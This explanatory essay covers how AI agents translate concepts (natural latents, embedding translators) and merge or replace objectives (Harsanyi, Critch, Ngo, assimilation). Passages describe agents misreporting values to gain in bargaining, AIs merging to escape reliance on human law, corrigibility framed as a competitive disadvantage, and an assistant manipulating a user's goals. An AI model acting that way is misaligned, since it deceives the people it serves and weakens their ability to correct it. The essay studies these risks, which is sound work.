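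In practice, concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits of uncertainty (a fair coin toss has one bit). If the mediation condition is off by ε_med bits and the redundancy condition by at most ε_red bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In a worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch determines the majority in the first to within 0.058 bits, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0, and the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. Dividing the flips into two large batches helps because the guarantee weakens as the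 number of parts grows.

The theorem limits the average uncertainty but not the cost of a mistake, so a small error in bits can still be expensive. In the dispute about "delivered", the two agents' records differed for only one order in 100. The driver's record leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether every case reached the storeroom. The two agents' concepts are nearly interchangeable by this measure, yet the rare exception left $1,080 in dispute.

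The theorem also proves that a translation exists without giving a way to find it. Suppose the supplier's agent stores two bits, one for a and one for whether s and a differ. Together the bits determine flu, but neither alone carries any information about it, so a researcher looking for a single "flu" signal inside that agent would find nothing. Wentworth and Lorell say agents still have to do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents, whether through the discussions that the ontology reconciliation draft proposes or in some other way.

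### Translating between neural networks

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and an embedding is such a list designed so that similar inputs get similar numbers. Two networks usually give the same sentence completely different numbers, but the pattern of similarities may be the same. Researchers first noticed this with single words. According to *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), word embeddings learned separately from different languages matched after a rotation, and researchers could find the rotation without any translated word pairs.

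In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues generalised such findings into the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when the networks learn from different kinds of data. They compared networks by checking whether each one places the same items close together, as *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains. On this measure, more capable language models were more similar to vision models.

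Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger claim, that a program can learn to translate between two networks' embeddings without examples of the same text embedded by both. Their program, vec2vec, trains on a million embeddings from each network, all of different passages. It learns to convert each set into a common form and from there into the other network's format. During training, a second program learns to distinguish converted embeddings from genuine ones, while vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable. Vec2vec is also penalized if converting an embedding to the other format and back changes it, or if texts that had similar embeddings before conversion no longer do afterwards.

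The passages came from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. To test a translator, the researchers gave it new texts and counted how often the converted embedding was closer to the right text than to any other. There were 8,192 candidates in each batch, or 800 for tweets. The results for five text networks depended on whether the two networks had the same underlying design:

| Test texts | Correct, same design (%) | Correct, different designs (%) |
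|---|---|---|
| Queries and Wikipedia answers | 99–100 | 82–100 |
| Tweets | 91–100 | 53–100 |
| Medical records | 46–100 | 1–60 |

The first column is weak evidence, because networks with the same design were already so alike that the researchers could match 99 to 100 per cent of their embeddings of Wikipedia text without translation. For networks with different designs, embeddings almost never matched without translation, so the 82 to 100 per cent matched after translation is impressive. But the training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

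Accuracy fell sharply on medical records, which contain jargon that rarely appears in the training passages. Even the worst translators did better than chance on these records, but a hospital couldn't rely on one that finds the right record one time in 100. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a network trained partly on images, ranged from 0 to 72 per cent.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) showed that a much simpler method can perform as well as vec2vec. The method groups each network's embeddings into 20 clusters, measures how similar the clusters are to one another, and matches the two sets by their patterns of similarity, much as one could match two unlabelled maps by the distances between towns. It uses these matches to calculate a rotation that converts one network's embeddings into the other's, then refines the rotation by repeatedly pairing each converted embedding with its nearest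 neighbours. With about 26,000 sentences from each network, the method was right 96 to 100 per cent of the time for the same pairs of networks. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. The success of a near-rotation suggests that these networks arrange sentences in almost the same shape. However, both sets of sentences came from one English dataset, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work for agents that read about different things.

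Neither method needs cooperation from the people whose data it translates. Jha and colleagues took embeddings of 50 corporate emails, translated them into another network's format and used existing tools to reconstruct the text. For some pairs of networks, the reconstructions revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of the emails. A company that shares only embeddings with a trading partner may therefore disclose more than it intends.

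### A shared world or shared data?

Some of the apparent convergence comes from the way researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that common measures of similarity rise as networks get deeper or wider, even if the networks haven't become more alike. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with chance scores from shuffled items, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. For example, two networks might both place surgical gloves next to examination gloves but differ in how close together they put them.

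This seems to conflict with Dar's rotations, which preserve all distances. The results may be compatible, because Dar compared text networks with each other, while Gröger and colleagues drew their conclusions partly from comparing vision and language networks. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that similarity between vision and language networks still rises with capability in newer models, provided the image captions are clean and informative. But this similarity remains well below that between networks that process the same kind of data.

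A deeper objection is that networks converge because almost all of them learn from things people made. People photograph what they find worth photographing, with cameras built for human eyes, and they write about much the same things. A vision network and a language network may both learn the concept "car" because people photograph and discuss cars. If so, their convergence would be weak evidence of what an agent with a different history would learn.

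This objection is hard to test on current systems. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) defends the idea of a shared reality but concedes that completely independent training data is unattainable for today's large models. It notes that images and text have very little direct overlap. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that two networks have memorised the same files, but photographs and captions still reflect the same human interests.

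Similar designs may also make networks alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, with randomly set parameters, were more alike than trained ones on a common measure of similarity, scoring 0.864 compared with 0.612. *Displacement Geometry* used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained models, so the result depends heavily on the measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared just four models and found that those of the same design family were more alike by one measure, while another measure didn't separate the families. The paper leaves open whether the convergence comes from shared data or from something more general.

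Theory doesn't settle the question either. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* proves that, for one family of training methods, networks trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. The proof assumes that all the data depict one world and that the training examples link the same states of it. A world already filtered through human interests could meet these assumptions just as well as an unfiltered one.

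For many practical purposes, it doesn't matter whether agents' concepts converge because they learn about the same world or because they learn from human data. If the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent both learned from human writing, they will probably share most everyday concepts either way. The cause matters more if one of them learned mainly from something else, such as vibration readings from glove-making machines. Its concepts should eventually resemble the other agent's if convergence comes from the world, but may not if it comes from human data. Current experiments give little reason for confidence either way.

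### The same concepts and different wants

Two networks that represent their inputs in the same way may still process them differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* finds that language models are similar mainly in the early processing of a question, and not in the steps that turn it into an answer. Agents that reason identically can also make different choices because they want different things.

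In *Decomposing Negotiating Value Alignment between multiple agents*, Alex Ray considers two agents that must agree on how to live together when neither can dominate the other. He suggests that they begin by sharing their values, which he divides into two parts. The first is ontology transmission, in which one agent conveys its concepts to the other. The second is value assignment, in which it then conveys the relative value it places on the things those concepts refer to. The natural latents theorem helps only with the first part.

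The hospital and the supplier could complete the first part and fail at the second. Suppose both agents mean the same things by "case", "price" and "delivered", and agree to set the price halfway between the most the hospital would pay and the least the supplier would accept. If those limits are $100 and $80 and both agents report them honestly, the price is $90. If the hospital's agent instead claims a limit of $92, the price falls to $86. If the supplier's agent also misstates its limit, claiming $94, no price satisfies both claims and there is no sale. A reply to Ray's post argues that an agent can gain by misreporting its values, so sharing values may not be a good first step. It also says that many organisms live together without exchanging concepts or values.

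The two parts also depend on each other, since an agent can't convey a value attached to a concept that the other agent lacks. Suppose the hospital wants extra gloves only in flu weeks when the north clinic's manager is away. A supplier's agent whose only latent is s can't represent this wish until it adds the latent a. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* makes a similar point about people, who cared about friends and trees long before anyone knew that these consist of quantum fields. An AI system can't pursue what people value unless it has concepts that match theirs.

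According to the same article, the system must also connect its own goals to these concepts, because it could otherwise keep an accurate record of what people care about and still pursue something else. A good salesperson, for example, often understands exactly what a customer wants while aiming for a commission.

The natural latents theorem does not cover what the agents want. Suppose the hospital's agent and the supplier's agent have identical models of the region, with the same latent for a flu wave and the same forecast of a 30 per cent chance of one next month. Their concepts translate perfectly, but the supplier's agent hopes for a flu wave because it would double the supplier's sales, even though it would overwhelm the hospital.

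## Merging: replacing two objectives by one agreed objective

The hospital's agent and the supplier's agent could end their clash over flu waves by merging, which means replacing their separate objectives with one joint objective that gives weight to both.

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares AI systems to companies that want to work together. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but the people who run the merged company still have aims of their own and always have to be kept in line. Two AIs could avoid this as well by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utilities and giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thinks is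 much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running.

Dai infers that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one. Minds that can't merge could each rewrite themselves to pursue the same combined objective, with a trusted third party to check that they have done so. This process might stop when only two groups remain, because no third party would be left to check them.

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots used the same laws among themselves as they used with people. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai later replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions for this purpose would probably be futile. Dai also argued that a corrigible AI, which allows people to shut it down or change it, could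 probably not merge with one that isn't corrigible in the same way. If merging is a competitive advantage, this safety measure would put corrigible AIs at a disadvantage.

### What a merger would take

To merge, the parties need objectives that somebody can read and combine. Dai's proposal is simplest for AIs with explicit utility functions, which today's language models don't have. Developers might be able to find the part of each neural network that evaluates outcomes and train a new network on a weighted average of the two evaluations, but it is hard to agree on weights without knowing what each part measures. Companies have closer to explicit objectives than these AIs do because they can often reduce their aims to profit, which is one reason they can merge.

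The parties also need to verify what they are building. They could jointly watch a factory or data centre produce the successor from an agreed program, then hand over their assets and shut down. Both sides would then know which objective the successor has, but not whether the other had reported its own objective honestly. The hospital's agent could falsely claim to find any price above $85 intolerable, and the successor would then be built with that aversion.

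Finally, both parties have to trust the successor with everything they own, and neither can walk away from a bad merger as they could from a bad contract. If these conditions hold, merging solves the problem of unenforceable promises, because there is no longer a second party to break them. The parties still need some other way to choose the joint objective.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that greatly narrows this choice. He was writing about how a society should weigh its members' interests, but the mathematics applies equally well to two programs. It concerns lotteries, meaning gambles that yield each outcome with a known probability, and has three premises:

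1. Each party ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
2. The joint agent also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
3. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the joint agent.

It follows that the joint utility is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities plus a constant. Mongin (1994) writes it as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where aᵢ is the weight on party i's utility uᵢ. The constant b does not affect any choice.

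*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi's original version used only indifference in the third premise. This allows negative weights, so a joint agent that always wanted the opposite of what both parties did would satisfy the premise. To exclude such agents, one can add that the joint agent must prefer one lottery to another whenever every party does.

To see why other joint objectives cause trouble, suppose the hospital and the supplier want a joint agent to choose their delivery schedule. Daily deliveries suit the hospital, monthly deliveries suit the supplier, and weekly deliveries are a compromise. Their utilities are:

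| Outcome | Hospital | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Daily deliveries | 10 | 0 |
| Weekly deliveries | 6 | 6 |
| Monthly deliveries | 0 | 10 |
| No deal | 3 | 3 |

Someone who cares about equality might propose a joint objective that adds the two utilities and subtracts the gap between them. Daily and monthly deliveries then score 0, weekly deliveries score 12, and no deal scores 6. If weekly deliveries become impossible, the joint agent must choose between tossing a coin to pick daily or monthly deliveries and calling off the deal. Each party prefers the toss, which is worth 5 to them on average, to no deal, which is worth 3. But the agent calls off the deal, because both outcomes of the toss score 0 under the joint objective and no deal scores 6.

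*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this argument to an AI that serves many people. It says that unless the AI puts their utilities on a common scale and adds them up, it can make a choice that is bad for everyone. A defender of equality can still reject the second premise by denying that a joint agent should judge a lottery only by its average. The theorem therefore shows what someone must give up to depart from a weighted sum, but it doesn't prove that departing from one is wrong.

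The first premise is also demanding, because it requires each party to have a definite preference, or definite indifference, between any two lotteries. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend the theorem to parties that can't compare some options. The joint preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums instead of a single one, so the joint agent may also be unable to compare some options.

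### Choosing the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. Let w be the hospital's weight and 1 − w the supplier's. Daily deliveries then score 10w, monthly deliveries score 10(1 − w), and weekly deliveries score 6 whatever the weights. The weekly compromise scores highest only if 10w and 10(1 − w) are both below 6, so w must be between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Hospital's weight | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | Joint agent's choice |
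|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | Monthly |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Weekly |
| 0.8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | Daily |

With a weight of 0.8, the joint agent chooses daily deliveries. This outcome is Pareto-efficient, since any change would make the hospital worse off. But the supplier gets 0, less than the 3 it would get with no deal, so it would never have agreed to the merger. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives an extreme example of the same problem, a policy that maximises one player's utility and ignores the other's. The policy is Pareto-efficient, but two nations would hardly agree to it.

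Even the right weight may not determine what the joint agent chooses. At exactly 0.6, daily and weekly deliveries both score 6, and so does any lottery between them. An even lottery gives the hospital 8 and the supplier 3, which is the most the hospital can get without making the supplier worse off than with no deal. But the joint agent could equally choose daily deliveries every time. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities slightly to remove such ties.

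Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950, applies the Nash rule from the concert game, but only to outcomes that give each party at least its disagreement point, the 3 it gets if there is no deal. Weekly deliveries give each party a gain of 3, so the product of their gains is 9. A coin toss between daily and monthly deliveries gives each a gain of 2, so the product is 4. No lottery among the three schedules gives a product above 9, so the Nash rule selects weekly deliveries.

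The rule also provides weights for the merged agent. If each party's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its gain, no outcome has a higher weighted sum than the Nash outcome. Here the gains are equal, so each party gets a weight of 0.5.

Using the disagreement point gives each party a reason to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. Suppose the hospital falsely claims that having no deal is worth 5 to it, when it is really worth 3. The Nash rule then selects a lottery with a 12.5 per cent chance of daily deliveries and an 87.5 per cent chance of weekly ones. The hospital's expected utility rises from 6 to 6.5, and the supplier's falls from 6 to 5.25. Critch lists this incentive to exaggerate among the problems a satisfactory theory of merging would have to solve.

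### When the parties expect different things

So far both parties have agreed on how likely each outcome is. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, shows how a merger can fail when they disagree. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each attempt costs $1, which would be worth 2 if spent on something else, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. If they stay separate, each tries its own combination and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge and average their beliefs, the new AI gives each combination a 45 per cent chance. It then expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from an attempt, which is less than 2, so it leaves the safe shut. The original AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

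Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, avoid this problem by keeping the parties' beliefs separate. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

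An even split gives each of them 20. They could instead instruct the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, which amounts to a bet on the colour. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum once it has seen the cake can't carry out this plan. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If it is below one third, Bob gets the whole cake, and in between the robot splits it. At exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, but even if the robot chooses between them by colour, either Alice or Bob gets at most 20 on average.

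Critch and Russell prove that an efficient robot must judge how well an action serves each party by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Alice gets the whole cake because her weight is now above two thirds. When the parties share beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

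Critch calls the wider project negotiable reinforcement learning. He hopes that making joint ownership more attractive will lead nations to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build separate ones.

The weights can shift drastically. Suppose the hospital and the supplier merge their buying and selling agents, and each month the hospital gives a 60 per cent chance to what actually happens while the supplier gives it 40 per cent. After a year the hospital's weight is about 130 times the supplier's. Both expected to gain when they signed, but the supplier has lost nearly all its influence because its forecasts were somewhat worse. Critch and Russell recognise that such a contract works only if the parties still honour it after the weights have shifted.

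The proof also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. This is unrealistic if one of them has seen evidence that the other hasn't. In the earlier example, the supplier saw orders from the whole region, so the hospital should try to learn from its forecast rather than bet against it. Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for information, but he leaves the method for future work. The theorem thus describes the terms of an efficient merger between parties that have finished learning from each other, but gives less guidance on how they should reach that point.

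### Ngo's case against a single maximiser

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that combining utilities in this way is a poor model of how agents form coalitions. His first objection is that a weighted sum is too inflexible. Suppose two agents have to divide 100 cakes, and each agent's utility is proportional to the number it gets. If their weights are unequal, the merged agent gives every cake to one of them. If the weights are equal, it is indifferent between all divisions, so a saving of one cent in delivery costs could decide who gets everything.

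The two agents may want their successor to value a fair division, but a weighted sum of their original utilities can't include that value. Ngo thinks this inflexibility is especially dangerous when agents can't foresee every situation their successor will face, which is always the case in practice.

The cake example makes the unusual assumption that each agent's utility rises in direct proportion to its share. For most agents, the hundredth cake adds less than the first. If each agent's utility is the square root of its share, equal weights give each of them 50 cakes, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give them about 69 and 31. Agents whose utility is proportional to their share would be just as happy with an even chance of all the cakes as with half of them for certain. They might even gain by giving all the cakes to whichever agent is cheaper to supply, if each is equally likely to be that agent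 and the savings pay for more cakes.

A lottery can solve a similar problem that Dai noticed. He imagines one AI that wants to turn at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe into paperclips and another that wants to turn at least 60 per cent of it into staples. A merged agent would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. An even chance for each goal might satisfy both. An agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a lottery to the better of the two options, but the AIs could toss a coin before they build the merged agent. Critch allows for this by assuming that the joint agent can make a random choice at the start and stick to it.

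Ngo replies that whoever loses the toss has a strong incentive to back out. This is a serious problem for parties that keep their own assets, such as a hospital and a supplier. It matters less if a successor already controls everything and the loser cannot resist it.

His second objection is that weighted sums reward dishonesty. Agents usually have to ask each other what they want, and each can gain by misreporting it, as the hospital did when it exaggerated the value of no deal. Ngo would rather have agents agree on a decision procedure in which honesty pays. His simplest example is sharing a cake by having one person cut and the other choose. The cutter can guarantee what they consider half the cake by cutting two pieces they value equally, and the chooser can take whichever piece they prefer.

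This method protects both people, but it doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half is vanilla. The cutter likes both equally, and the chooser wants only chocolate. A cutter who knows this can put slightly more than half of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. The chooser takes the first piece, and the cutter gets nearly three quarters of the cake. A cutter who doesn't know the chooser's taste might divide both flavours equally. This is safe but wasteful, because the cutter could then swap chocolate for the chooser's vanilla, which would make the chooser better off without making the cutter worse off.

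### Coalitional agency

Ngo's alternative to the single maximiser is coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of smaller agents that keep their own goals and cooperate under rules they have accepted. He has suggested that the members settle what the coalition believes through prediction markets, where they trade claims about the future and the prices serve as shared probabilities. Members would bid in auctions for the right to carry out their plans. They would vote on disputes about values, perhaps with a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

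Ngo thinks Critch's result supports the markets, since parties that shift weight to the better forecaster are in effect betting their influence on their predictions. The support is limited because Critch's joint agent already knows everyone's beliefs and utilities, so his proof doesn't show that agents who hide them would choose a market.

An earlier post, *Coalitional agency*, calls the approach "speculative and vague" and lists unsolved problems. Nobody outside the coalition enforces the agreements among its members, so a member that becomes more powerful may break a promise its earlier self made. A coalition may also become dysfunctional if every member has a say in every decision. The post compares coalitional agents to the United States, which began as a union of states and still balances their rights against the benefits of central power. The comparison shows that coalitions can last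 without merging their members' goals, but not that they outperform a single agent.

The main reply to Ngo uses the same mathematics as Critch and Russell. Two parties have no reason to settle for a merger that isn't Pareto-efficient. If they can use lotteries, every efficient plan maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own beliefs. An efficient merger therefore acts as a single maximiser, perhaps after an initial coin toss. By this argument, if a coalition behaves in any other way, at least one party could do better without the other doing worse.

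Ngo accepts the mathematics but doubts the parties can build such an agent. Suppose the most efficient arrangement between two people is for one to make every decision while taking the other's wishes into account. The second person would be right to refuse, because nothing would oblige the first to keep considering those wishes. Ngo argues that countries tolerate some of the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason. Agents may likewise prefer a less efficient arrangement in which each keeps some power.

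An older result in economics supports Ngo when the parties' objectives are private. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit price, when it is uncertain whether the buyer's limit is above the seller's. They proved that no arrangement can at once make honesty the best strategy for both, leave both willing to take part, work without outside money and complete every sale that would benefit both. Parties with hidden preferences therefore have to give something up, often some efficiency. The reply to Ngo is correct about agents that can read each other's objectives and trust their successor, but his objections apply to other agents.

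### Can every member gain by pooling?

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) studies a different kind of merger. It represents an agent by the probabilities with which the agent brings about each outcome. It assumes that an outcome's utility to the agent is the logarithm of its probability, so the more likely the agent makes an outcome, the more it wants it. Several agents then combine their probabilities into a single set, which describes how the group will act.

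Linear pooling and logarithmic pooling are two ways to merge agents' probabilities. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. For each outcome, logarithmic pooling raises each agent's probability to the power of that agent's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. With two equally weighted agents, this means taking the square root of the product of their probabilities for each outcome, then rescaling.

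Suppose two agents both favour weekly deliveries but differ over the alternatives:

| | Weekly (%) | Daily (%) | Monthly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's agent | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Supplier's agent | 80 | 1 | 19 |
| Linear pool | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Logarithmic pool | 90 | 5 | 5 |

The hospital's agent and the supplier's agent each have an average utility of about −0.54 when acting alone. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so a figure closer to zero is better. Each agent's average rises to −0.51 under logarithmic pooling and falls to −0.81 under linear pooling. Logarithmic pooling benefits both because it makes their shared favourite more likely and gives little weight to any outcome that one of them strongly dislikes.

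Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make every agent better off in this sense. Linear pooling is equivalent to picking one agent at random and letting it decide, so each agent risks an outcome it would almost never have chosen. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every agent if there are at least three possible outcomes, but not if there are only two.

To see why two outcomes aren't enough, suppose the options are daily and monthly deliveries, and the first agent gives daily deliveries a lower probability than the second does. The pool's probability lies between theirs, so it is higher than the first agent's and lower than the second's. The first agent gains from this change only if its own probability is above 50 per cent, and the second gains only if its own is below 50 per cent. The first agent's probability is lower than the second's, so they can't both gain.

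Since utilities are logarithms of probabilities in this model, logarithmic pooling adds utilities with fixed weights, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The pooled agent is more likely to choose an outcome the higher its weighted sum, but it doesn't always choose the best one. Linear pooling resembles the random ballot that Ngo has suggested for coalitions. The paper he co-wrote therefore gives some support to the weighted sums he criticised and counts against the random ballot.

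The assumption about utility limits what the result can show, because an agent may want an outcome very much but rarely bring it about when it is difficult to achieve. Lee and colleagues prove that pooling can benefit an agent while harming one of the smaller agents that make it up, much as a merger can benefit a company but harm one of its departments.

Their test of whether an agent benefits is also much stricter than the one used in bargaining. Pooling must be better for the agent than having its own way completely, while in bargaining theory a deal only has to be better than no deal. Weekly deliveries in the earlier example would fail the stricter test, because each party gets 6 and could have 10 if it decided alone. Both would still accept them, since neither can impose its own schedule and having no deal is worth only 3.

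## Assimilation: when one side's objectives replace the other's

In assimilation, two parties continue to act together, but one side's objectives have replaced the other's, and the side that lost its objectives would not have accepted the change as a bargain beforehand. A merger also leaves a single objective, but one that keeps part of what each party wanted. A simple case of assimilation is a hospital's buying agent that has learned to rate offers by the supplier's profit.

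Assimilation is easy to miss because the usual signs of trouble, such as haggling and misread messages, disappear. Somebody usually complains after a war or a failed sale, but the assimilated party no longer recognises that it has a reason to complain.

### Why measures of joint welfare miss it

In the delivery schedule example, weekly deliveries were worth 6 to each side, monthly deliveries 10 to the supplier and 0 to the hospital, and no deal 3 to each. Suppose that after a year the hospital's agent rates the schedules exactly as the supplier does, and the two agents switch from weekly to monthly deliveries. Both now rate the result at 10, so their combined score rises from 12 to 20, and the product of their gains over no deal, which the Nash rule uses, rises from 9 to 49. But by the hospital's original objective, monthly deliveries are worth 0, which is less than the 3 it would get with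 no deal.

The same thing happens with any measure that is based on the agents' current objectives and rises with each side's satisfaction. Once both sides have the supplier's objective, the supplier's favourite schedule is best for both, so the measure shows perfect cooperation.

One partial fix is to record each side's original objective and score the outcome against that as well. This reveals the hospital's loss, but it also counts every good change of mind as a loss. For example, an adult who has learned to enjoy vegetables scores badly against their childhood wish to eat only chips. A further test is needed to distinguish such changes from assimilation.

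### Three tests

Three questions help:

- **Prior acceptance:** would the side that changed have agreed to the change beforehand, if it had known where it would lead?
- **Continuing influence:** does its original objective still affect what the two sides do?
- **Freedom to refuse:** could it have turned the change down, and can it still leave?

The definition includes prior acceptance, but this is often the hardest part to establish because nobody asked at the time. The other two questions provide indirect evidence of it.

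Continuing influence is the easiest to test by experiment. Suppose two versions of the monthly schedule are each worth 10 by the supplier's objective, but the first is worth 0 and the second 4 by the hospital's original objective. A merged agent that gives the hospital's objective any weight will choose the second version, while an agent that has adopted only the supplier's objective will be indifferent. The experiment therefore distinguishes assimilation from a very unequal merger, which ordinary choices may not do.

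A hospital's freedom to refuse depends on practical preparations. It can go back if it keeps an old copy of its agent and buys a tenth of its gloves elsewhere, but if it has done neither, leaving may interrupt its supply for months.

### Four hard cases

A hospital buyer cares only about price until a colleague shows her records proving that the cheapest supplier withholds its workers' wages. She comes to care about the workers and pays more for gloves. She might have said no if asked beforehand whether she wanted to end up paying more, but she might well have agreed to change her mind whenever she saw sound evidence and had time to check it. So when we ask whether someone would have accepted a change beforehand, we should consider how it came about as well as its result.

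*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, includes instructions for recognising conversations in which an assistant has distorted a user's values. The instructions exclude genuine moral learning, in which the user reflects on the assistant's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values. This is a sensible standard for sorting conversations, but it relies partly on how the user feels after the change, and someone whose values had been completely replaced might feel the same. A better test would be to show the buyer that the wage records were forged. If good reasons persuaded her, she should reconsider, because she would still be applying her own standards of evidence.

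The founder of a small glove company values it at $10 million as an independent business and sells it to a rival for $12 million. The rival ends her practice of giving free gloves to poor clinics. Her original objective no longer influences the company, but this isn't assimilation, because she knew what she was giving up and chose the money. She could have accepted a lower price in return for a clause that kept the donations going.

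The verdict changes if the rival first threatens to sell below cost until her company is worth only $4 million, then offers $5 million. She would accept only because the rival had made refusing worse, so "beforehand" must mean before the pressure began. It also matters who accepts, because a majority of shareholders can usually bind the rest, and the employees and the clinics have no vote.

Suppose 100 families speak a minority language. A family that raises its children in the language of the nearby market gains 3 from better trade, but every other family loses 0.05 because it has fewer people to talk to in its own language. Each family gains by switching, whatever the others do. If all switch, each gains 3 but loses 99 × 0.05 = 4.95, which leaves it 1.95 worse off. Every family agreed to its own switch, but the community as a whole would have rejected the result. If every other family lost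 only 0.02 from each switch, the total loss per family would be 1.98 and the community would be better off.

Two generations later, hardly anyone misses a language they never learned, so a survey of current preferences would find no loss in either version. A family can refuse to switch, but refusing gets harder as schools and courts stop using the old language. Families that raise their children with both languages may get most of the trade without losing the old language, which is closer to interoperability.

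In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues formalised in 2016, a person and a robot receive the same payoff, determined by the person's preferences. The robot doesn't know these preferences at first and has to learn them from what the person does. The robot adopts the person's objective completely and never had a chance to refuse. But if the robot had no objective before, nothing was replaced, and it was designed to adopt the person's goals. The case would be harder to judge if developers retrained a system whose earlier objectives mattered morally.

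The direction of the change therefore matters. The hospital wants its agent to adopt the hospital's goals, not the supplier's, and accepting the agent's help does not mean agreeing to let it change what the staff want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging. She ends up eating badly and is truly content. The assistant aimed at her satisfaction throughout, but it shifted her goals towards ones that were easy to satisfy.

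Something similar can happen even when the user's stated objective stays the same. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), an AI agent may pursue that objective while gradually reducing the user's ability to revise it. The freedom to refuse should therefore include the freedom to reconsider one's own objectives.

### Old preferences or new?

Philosophers and economists described this problem in people long before AI assistants existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster starts from the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and concludes they are sour. The fox stops wanting the grapes without choosing to or noticing why. Elster calls preferences that change in this way adaptive. If welfare means getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm.

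Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning, as when a fox tastes the grapes and finds them sour, and from deliberately training oneself to want less. One way to tell adaptation from learning is to bring the grapes within reach, since a fox that had only adapted will probably want them again. Elster also argues that if someone is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity can't have shaped their wish to do it. This is a good reason to take the freedom to refuse seriously. Modern persuasion weakens the argument, because an advertiser or an AI system can shape a wish without removing any options.

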